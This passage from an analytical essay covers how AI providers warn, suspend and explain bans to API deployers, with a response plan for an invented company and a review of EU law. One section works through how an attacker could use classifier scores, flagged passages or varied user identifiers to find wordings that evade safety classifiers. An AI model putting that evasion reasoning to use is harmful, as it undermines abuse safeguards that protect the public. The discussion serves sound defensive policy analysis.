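Very different rates of wrongful bans can produce the same number of reversals. Suppose 100,000 of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, half of those users appealed, and Anthropic accepted 84% of their appeals. Anthropic would then reverse 42,000 bans. If instead 1.14 million bans were wrong, 5% of those users appealed, and Anthropic accepted 74% of their appeals, it would also reverse about 42,000. Fewer than 1% of bans were wrong in the first case and 10% in the second, but both would produce the same row in the table, assuming Anthropic never reverses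 a correct ban.

People who appeal also differ from those who don't. A company that has lost its main tool has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who used a free account twice may not bother. A spammer with hundreds of accounts may appeal none of the bans or automate appeals for all of them. Anthropic decides the appeals itself, so a mistake that its reviewers repeat on appeal never appears as a reversal. Some reversals may also relate to bans from an earlier period.

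The totals are even less useful to an API deployer. Anthropic doesn't break them down by product or reason, and they cover breaches of its terms and its rules on supported regions as well as misuse of the models. A reseller who opens 1,000 accounts to get around the region rules could add 1,000 bans, while a company serving 20,000 people through one API organization might add one. The figures also leave out warnings, which most deployers would want to know about.

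Some evidence suggests that resale is a large part of Anthropic's enforcement problem. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) describes a market of middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts. Citing Anthropic's share prospectus, the Russian newspaper reports that customers Anthropic later found in breach provided 5% to 7% of the company's revenue from January to September 2026, which the newspaper calculates as $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion. The prospectus also warns that finding and investigating violations takes time, so a ban may concern traffic from weeks or months earlier.

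### A response plan for the example agent

Suppose OpenAI emails the invented company to warn that its organization has repeatedly sent high-risk requests and has seven days to stop. The email doesn't identify a user, request or date.

**The company should check that the notice is real**, because a phishing email can easily pose as a suspension threat. The employee at the agricultural company at first suspected phishing. Someone at the company should log in to the provider's website, without using the links in the email, and look for the same notice. A matching safety case in OpenAI's API would also confirm it. Anthropic shows after login that an organization is on hold, and Google Cloud has displayed policy notices in its console. If the company finds no matching notice, it can ask support through the provider's help page. This check works even when the notice is vague, unless a ban has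 locked out every administrator.

The company should turn off automatic log deletion before it investigates anything. The logs include prompts and outputs, refusals, moderation scores, tool calls, user identifiers and API key records. If the notice gives no dates, the company doesn't know which period matters and has to save everything it still has. Thirty days of traffic would be six million requests, or about 240 gigabytes if each contains 40 kilobytes of text.

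A provider may delete its copy of the prompts and outputs before a dispute is resolved. Google keeps Gemini API prompts and outputs for 55 days for abuse monitoring, and AWS keeps the traffic it retains from certain Bedrock models for up to 30 days. After that, the deployer's log might be the only record. Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate for customers for whom it has switched off human review. If the flagged material might include child sexual abuse images, the deployer should get legal advice before anyone copies or opens it.

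**The company can narrow the search to likely users.** If OpenAI provides an identifier, this takes one lookup. Otherwise, the company can rank users by its own signals, such as cybersecurity refusals and sudden increases in traffic. That ranking would put a user who sends 40 requests a day for attack code at or near the top, but not someone who sends three a week, especially if OpenAI's classifiers caught those requests without returning anything to the company.

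At a limit of four flags a week, the shortlist from the previous section would contain about 467 innocent people, most of them in security or biology. Switching off code execution for everyone on the shortlist for a few days would make more sense than closing their accounts. A reviewer can then start with the users who have the most flags. The company should also rule out a stolen API key, because the thief wouldn't appear on any list of its users.

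When OpenAI's notice gives no details, finding the user responsible is the step most likely to fail. The company can rank only the activity it can see, and it can't check whether the person it finds is the one OpenAI objected to.

**The company should fix the problem and record what it changed.** Removing the abuser may not be enough to keep access. In the first section's example, the provider counted about 240 flags a day, and the 200 false ones would remain after the abuser was gone, a drop of only 17%. If OpenAI's threshold were 220 a day, the company would be below it, but if it were 150, the company would still lose access. Since OpenAI doesn't publish the threshold, the company should also remove anything in its prompts and tool results that needlessly triggers flags.

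The developer in the forum thread needed to add moderation quickly but worried that checking each message first would add half a second or more of delay. They asked whether OpenAI would accept a check that runs in parallel with the model and cancels the response if the message fails. One reply supported running the calls in parallel. Another suggested checking everything from new users and progressively less from those with a clean record. A parallel check keeps users from seeing a bad answer, but the prompt still reaches the model, so the check may not reduce the flags that OpenAI counts.

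A useful record of the fix would give the date of each change, the number of users affected and the number of flags per day before and after. If the company doesn't know what caused the warning, it should say that it found and fixed a possible cause, because admitting to the wrong violation could make things worse.

**Appeal or reply before the deadline.** The appeal can go in on Tuesday or Wednesday while the investigation continues. OpenAI asks for the user ID and organization ID, the reasons the customer thinks the decision was a mistake, and, where relevant, the dates of any suspected unauthorised access and the steps taken since. Its list doesn't mention request IDs, but they let a reviewer check the company's explanation against real traffic. The invented company's appeal might contain:

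- the organization ID and the date and type of the notice
- ten request IDs with times in UTC, each with one sentence on what the user was doing
- the changes made so far and the resulting drop in flags
- a request for one example, or at least a policy category and a range of dates.

If the notice gives no specifics, the ten requests are guesses, and OpenAI may reply that they aren't the ones that concerned it. The company would still learn something from that reply. The last item is worth including even though OpenAI doesn't promise to answer it. Some customers may have a legal right to be given reasons, which the next section covers.

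Other providers want different details. For the Azure block, the Microsoft moderator asked for the subscription, the resource name and a short description of the use. AWS wants customers to reply in the original email thread. A customer who can't fix the problem while suspended can say so and promise to fix it as soon as access returns. Anthropic's form for banned accounts requires the customer to log in with the banned account, so a business has to know which employee uses that account and be able to reach them. In October, Anthropic warned that replies were taking longer than normal.

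By Wednesday, the company should be ready to keep its service running if the appeal fails. It needs an account with a second provider, prompts already tested there, and rate limits high enough for its traffic. Its 200,000 daily requests average about 139 a minute. At 10,000 tokens each, that's nearly 1.4 million tokens a minute, which may exceed a new account's limit. Sending 1% of harmless traffic to the second provider throughout the year would reveal most problems before an emergency.

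A second model on the same cloud doesn't help if the whole cloud account is suspended. Hale (2026), in *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*, reports a major outage at Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications. Railway blamed the outage on Google Cloud, which it said had wrongly suspended its account. The case had nothing to do with AI abuse, but a suspension for AI abuse would look the same to a deployer's users. Opening a new account with the provider that suspended the old one is also risky. One of the OpenAI users in November said he had lost an account because it was supposedly linked to an earlier closed one.

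If the company moves all 20,000 users to the second provider at once before finding the abuser, the abuser's traffic will move too, and the second provider could also send a warning. Until the investigation ends, the company can leave code execution off for everyone on the shortlist and move the rest of its users first.

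## Why providers disclose so little, and what the law requires

The invented company's appeal asked OpenAI for one example of the offending traffic, or at least a policy category and a date range. OpenAI probably had some of this when it sent the warning, because something in its records must have triggered it. Providers rarely explain why they leave such details out. OpenAI has given one reason, which concerns customers whose prompts it doesn't keep. The other reasons below are inferences from providers' safeguards and published rules.

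### Reasons for withholding details

OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* (September 2026) deals with agents that may have misread their instructions. OpenAI writes that it is "unable to provide a detailed explanation of what was detected" if the request used zero data retention (ZDR). A provider can't quote a prompt it has deleted, but it could save the request ID, the time and the category when the classifier runs. OpenAI's alerts about these agents seem to work roughly this way, since OpenAI warns that the reason can be missing for ZDR requests but gives no such warning about the request and response IDs. Deletion also can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI says it can't give a detailed explanation for some chats on mobile devices either.

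Privacy is a good reason not to put prompts in notices. A warning email may go to an office manager who should not see a user's question about an illness. A request ID avoids this problem because only staff with access to the deployer's logs can look up the text. The deployer sent the prompt, so it learns nothing new about the user from the ID.

The most obvious reason to disclose little is probably to prevent evasion. Someone whose request fails can change it and try again, and the more they know about the block, the fewer attempts they need. Anthropic comes closest to giving this reason, since it charges for some refusals to hinder large-scale probing. But it still discloses the category of those refusals, which suggests it doesn't think the category helps attackers much.

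The deployer may also be the abuser. Some of the prohibitions in Anthropic's usage policy apply most clearly to dishonest deployers. For example, a customer may not give access to a person Anthropic has banned, or resell Claude through a service that disguises which product is making the requests. A company that does this on purpose can learn from a detailed notice what to hide.

Some flags may be part of an investigation. Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the authorities, and identifying the flagged request too early could warn a suspect who works for the deployer. Other flags may depend on a pattern across several accounts, which the provider couldn't fully explain without revealing other customers' activity. These are strong reasons for silence in a small share of cases, but they don't justify leaving the request ID out of an ordinary cybersecurity warning. If a provider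 left IDs out only during investigations, though, a missing ID would itself warn the suspect, so the provider would have to leave them out of some ordinary notices too.

OpenAI says it is still calibrating its cybersecurity systems, but doesn't give this as a reason for vague notices. A provider might reasonably fear that deployers would suspend innocent users over an unreviewed flag, but a deployer that can find the flagged request often has the context to correct a mistake. OpenAI describes the safety alerts it sends by webhook as "approved", which suggests some kind of check before sending, but it doesn't say who or what approves them.

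Staff time may matter more than any of these reasons. If Anthropic's staff had spent ten minutes explaining the decision on each of the 398,000 appeals from the first half of 2026, the work would have taken about 66,000 hours, or roughly 74 people working full-time for six months, though most of those appeals probably didn't come from API deployers. That is a reason not to write individual explanations, but a weak reason to leave out a few extra fields, such as a stored request ID, which software could attach automatically.

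A discussion on OpenAI's forum gives some support to the idea that providers disclose little partly because they lack the features to disclose more. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, the developer who had received an unexplained warning asked OpenAI to disclose the request that triggered it, the relevant section of the policy and a short description of the behaviour. The warning had arrived about a day after the developer finished building a tool to export account records. Someone who appeared to be on OpenAI's staff called the suggestion useful feedback and promised to pass it on, but gave no timeline. They didn't claim that disclosure would help attackers, though a single forum reply isn't a statement of policy.

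### What an attacker learns from each detail

How much a detail helps an attacker depends on what they already know. The table compares the details a provider could add to a refusal or a warning.

| Detail | What an honest deployer learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Policy category | Where to start looking | Usually what they already know |
| Request ID for a refusal | The user, task and text, from its own log | Nothing new |
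| Request ID for a flag on an answered request | The same | That the provider noticed this request |
| User identifier | Whose traffic to review | That the provider noticed this account |
| Score | How sure the classifier was | Whether a change made detection less likely |
| Flagged passage | What to remove or fix | Which words to rewrite |

Someone who asks for malware and gets a refusal knows which request failed and can guess the category, so adding both to the notice would barely weaken the provider's security. An honest deployer with 20,000 users and an agent that reads web pages can't guess which request failed or what category it fell under.

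For answered requests, disclosing a few flags gives deployers most of the benefit of a full list with much less risk of helping attackers avoid detection. Suppose an attacker sends 100 versions of a request for attack code and gets an answer to all of them, while the provider quietly flags 12. A complete list of the 12 request IDs would show the attacker that the other 88 wordings had escaped notice. If the provider disclosed only three of the IDs, the attacker wouldn't know whether any of the other 97 requests had been flagged, but an honest deployer could still use the three to find the user and start an investigation.

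Scores help attackers more. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores 0.5 or higher, and a harmful request scores 0.92. The attacker has thought of 20 possible edits, but making more than five would render the request useless. Five of the 20 each lower the score by 0.09, and the rest do nothing. Making all five of those edits lowers the score to 0.47, which passes, but making only four leaves it at 0.56, which is still blocked.

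With scores, the attacker can test each edit separately and find the five that help in 20 requests. Without scores, any edit tried alone produces another refusal. There are 15,504 ways to choose five edits from 20, so blind guessing would take about 7,750 attempts on average. A skilled attacker would do much better, and real classifiers don't add up edits this neatly. Still, the example shows why a provider might reasonably refuse to publish the scores of its enforcement classifiers. Moderation scores are less of a problem if they come from a separate model, because an edit that lowers the moderation score may not lower the enforcement score.

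It is harder to judge how much an attacker gains when the provider identifies the flagged passage. If one of 16 sections in a prompt causes the refusal by itself, an attacker can find it in four requests by removing half the remaining suspect sections each time, so naming the section saves only those four requests. The attacker saves more if the provider highlights the exact words, or if several passages together cause the refusal.

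A provider could instead name the part of the request that caused the flag, such as the system prompt, the user's message or the third tool result, without quoting any of it. For the refused library question, the engineer would see "tool result" and know to check the 12,000-token web page. An attacker who wrote the whole request would learn little from the label. The main difficulty may be technical, since a classifier that scores the whole text at once can't necessarily attribute its result to one part.

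### Whether small disclosures add up

A provider could reply that an attacker can combine details from thousands of requests, so each type of detail should be judged by the total it reveals across them. If a response reveals only whether the request passed, the attacker learns at most one bit per request. If it also gives one of Anthropic's five categories or the null value for a blocked request, there are seven possible outcomes, and the limit rises to log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. A score from 0 to 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and reveals up to about 6.7 bits.

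Over 1,000 requests, the limits are 1,000, 2,800 and 6,700 bits. In practice the category adds far less information than these limits allow, because an attacker who asks only for malware will nearly always see either an answer or `cyber`. A score reveals something new on every request, even those that pass.

Warnings are also much rarer than refusals. If an organization received one warning a week with three request IDs, it would collect 156 examples a year. An abuser who sends 40 requests a day for attack code could get 14,600 refusals a year, so withholding the 156 examples would do little to slow them. The argument that attackers could accumulate examples is more convincing for flags on answered requests, because attackers have no other way to learn that the classifier flagged them.

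A complicit deployer could exploit user identifiers to learn which wordings of a harmful request the provider catches. The deployer chooses the identifiers, so it could attach a different one to each wording and see which identifiers appear in the provider's notices. The provider can make this harder by reporting an identifier only after repeated flags. If it took 20 flags, testing 100 wordings could take 2,000 requests, and the flags would also count against the organization. OpenAI's human review and warnings before it cuts off a single user should also slow such tests.

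A complicit deployer can also warn the user, issue a new identifier and carry on. But the provider can watch what happens after it sends the notice. If the deployer is honest, the flagged activity should stop or change once the deployer acts. If the same requests return the next day under a new identifier, the provider has better grounds than before for suspending the organization. Abuse may continue while the provider waits, so this approach makes little sense for something as dangerous as help with a biological weapon.

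### Designs that disclose part of the evidence

Providers have options between a vague email and a full transcript. Some have already built systems that disclose part of the evidence, and other options would be fairly simple extensions of these systems.

A provider could send each deployer a delayed or aggregated report, such as a weekly count of flags by user and category. A user with 280 requests for attack code would be obvious, but the report wouldn't show which wording triggered each flag. Microsoft already offers a similar abusive-user report. Attackers could still learn which wordings are flagged by sending each one under a different user identifier. To prevent this, the provider could leave out users with fewer than ten flags, but the report would then miss an abuser who sends only three attack requests a week.

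Delay alone is a weak defence. In the scoring example, the attacker could send all 20 edited requests at once, wait a week for the scores and then combine the five good edits. A delay hinders an attacker only when each attempt depends on the result of the last. It also clearly harms honest deployers, because the abuser could send 280 more requests before the company heard about the first.

**Notices limited to identifiers.** OpenAI's warnings about a single `safety_identifier` already work this way, but they depend on a working webhook. OpenAI says it retries delivery for up to 72 hours. If the deployer's endpoint breaks just before OpenAI sends a notice on Friday evening and stays down until Tuesday, the notice may never arrive. Deployers set up these notices for the organization, separately from the webhooks for individual projects, so a company could easily have one without the other.

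Software that suspends users automatically should verify the signature on each notice, since anyone who learns the endpoint's address could send a forged warning about an innocent user. It should also check the `webhook-id` header, because OpenAI occasionally delivers the same event twice. Without that check, a rule that suspends users after two warnings could suspend someone who had received only one.

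Abuse warnings could identify requests without including their text, by using request and response IDs as OpenAI's misalignment alerts do. OpenAI has already built the delivery system, but an ID is useful only if the deployer kept a log. A company that asks for zero data retention and also deletes its own prompts couldn't look up the request.

OpenAI also doesn't run this monitoring on its Chat Completions API, and says that the alerts aren't a complete audit history. A deployer that tries to retrieve an alert may get a 404 error because the record is missing, is incomplete or can't be accessed with the deployer's credentials. A deployer that sees no alerts therefore can't assume that nothing happened.

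Users of OpenAI's own products can get more information than API deployers. In ChatGPT, a user whose conversation is paused can open a "Review findings" panel, read a full explanation and sometimes let the agent continue. API deployers can't resume a stopped conversation, and the alerts they receive give at most a category description as the reason. Security alone doesn't easily explain this difference, because an attacker could use ChatGPT too.

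Providers could give verified customers the IDs of flagged requests, or even the flagged passages, at less risk than giving them to anonymous accounts. Providers already check who some of their customers are. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, for example, approves a specific person or service, tied to a specific organization, project and model. A higher level of access needs separate approval, and customers of the specialist model GPT-6 Cyber must also list the IP addresses they will use.

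Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic currently mentions more detailed notices as part of its programs for approved users. Verification also has drawbacks, since a verified company can employ a malicious person or lose its API key. Large companies with lawyers and security staff would find it easiest to qualify, while a small deployer that can't work out a vague warning on its own might get no further detail.

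The best compromise is probably a warning that gives a policy category, a date range, the affected identifiers and a few request IDs. The provider can share these without publishing a score or quoting a prompt. It could make an exception for investigations and for evidence that would reveal another customer's activity.

### The Digital Services Act

In the European Union, a provider may sometimes have to give reasons. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to send a statement of reasons when they remove a user's content or suspend an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must be as specific as reasonably possible and cover the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, the term the user allegedly broke and how to challenge the decision. That would give a deployer much of what the invented company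 asked for, though not necessarily a request ID.

It is unclear whether a model API is a hosting service under the DSA, which defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at that user's request. A deployer sends a prompt to get an answer, and doesn't usually ask the provider to store it. If the provider keeps a copy to look for abuse, it does so for its own purposes. On this reading, Article 17 doesn't apply when a provider cuts off ordinary text generation. The definition doesn't mention AI models, however, so a court or regulator could interpret it differently.

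The argument that Article 17 applies is stronger when the provider stores something at the deployer's request, as many APIs now do with uploaded files, saved conversations or agent sessions. If a provider closed an account over the contents of those files, the deployer could argue that it had lost a hosting service and should receive reasons. The provider might answer that it acted because of the prompts. A deployer with stored files should therefore mention them if it asks for a statement of reasons.

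Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is consistent with the narrower reading. It covers only certain aspects of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from May to December 2025, and doesn't mention the API. Anthropic adds that the official reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The report shows where Anthropic thinks its reporting duties apply, but Anthropic's view doesn't determine what the law requires.

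OpenAI's legal position changed in August 2026, though mainly for ChatGPT. ChatGPT is now a "Very Large Online Search Engine", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission regards it as a "hybrid service" because it can answer prompts partly by searching the web. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, well above the 45 million threshold, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

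The designation requires OpenAI to meet duties such as risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers by January 2027. The duties Mondaq lists don't include explaining restrictions to API customers. Article 17 applies to hosting services, so designating ChatGPT as a search engine doesn't by itself extend the article to OpenAI's API.

The boundaries of the designation are still uncertain. Before it was made, Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* quoted the legal scholar Joan Barata, who objected that only some features of ChatGPT could strictly count as search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission to answer many of the open questions through its supervision over the following months. For now, an ordinary ChatGPT user may have a clearer way to get an explanation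 than a company paying for the API. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* describes moderation decisions and appeals among the company's procedures for protecting ChatGPT's users.

Deployers may have their own duties under Article 17. The invented company stores conversations and files for its users, so it may well be a hosting service. Suppose OpenAI warns it about user 4821, who lives in France, and the company closes that user's account because of what was in their files. The company may then have to tell the user what facts it relied on. OpenAI's safety case might not contain those facts, so the company would need to find evidence in its own logs before it could write a proper statement. This is another reason not to close an account based on an identifier alone.

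### Other EU rules

The EU's platform-to-business regulation (2019/1150) protects companies that use online marketplaces, app stores and similar services. When one of these services restricts or suspends a business, it must give the business a statement of reasons that refers to specific facts. Before a complete termination, the business should normally receive the statement at least 30 days in advance. There are exceptions, including for repeated violations of the service's terms.

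However, the regulation covers services through which businesses offer goods or services to consumers, with the aim of starting direct transactions between them. A model API works behind the deployer's product, and the agent's customers find the company through its website, not through OpenAI's API. The regulation therefore probably doesn't cover an API suspension. A directory of outside apps inside a chat product would be a closer fit, if businesses used it to reach consumers.

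The regulation may also be repealed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing it as part of a package to simplify digital law, with a transitional period for some provisions. The proposal alone didn't end the regulation, but a deployer that wants to rely on it should check the status of the repeal.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limitations for the companies that build on them, which the Act calls downstream providers. The minimum contents include the acceptable use policy, the types of input and output, and the technical requirements for integrating the model. They don't include flags, warnings or reasons for suspending a particular customer. A provider could therefore comply by explaining its rules in advance, without explaining how it applied them to a particular customer.

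Article 25 of the EU AI Act could help in a narrower group of cases. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and assistance it needs to comply with the Act. Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that builds such a system could argue that it needs prompt notice of blocks that might interrupt or distort its results. The agreement only has to cover what the company needs for compliance, so it wouldn't automatically include evidence about an abusive user. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to public authorities, but not to their customers.

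### What contracts can add

These limits leave many deployers dependent on their contract with the provider, although national contract or competition law may help in some cases. Under its usage policy, Anthropic "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access" if it suspects that a customer may have violated the policy. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to giving a warning, a minimum notice period or reasons.

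OpenAI is a little more specific about permanent account closures. In June 2026, it wrote on a help page that the notice contains the reason and the available next steps, though the reason could still be as broad as "cyber abuse". A help page describes what a company does and may not give customers an enforceable right, so a deployer that needs one should look for it in the signed agreement.

Large customers may be able to negotiate a contract clause on notice of enforcement. Google's logging exemption for customers with a negotiated master agreement shows that terms on abuse monitoring can vary by contract. A useful clause would require the provider to include the policy category, a date range, the affected user identifiers and at least one request ID with any warning or suspension. It could let the provider withhold details when the law forbids disclosure or when they would reveal another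 customer's data. It could also name two contacts at the deployer and require the provider to answer an appeal within a fixed number of days.

If a customer negotiates less logging and the provider stores no prompts, the provider may have no example to send, so the contract should say which IDs and categories the provider will keep. A deployer that buys a model through a cloud platform may have its contract with the platform, while the model's developer runs some of the checks. In that case, the contract should also require the platform to ask the developer for the reason and pass it on.
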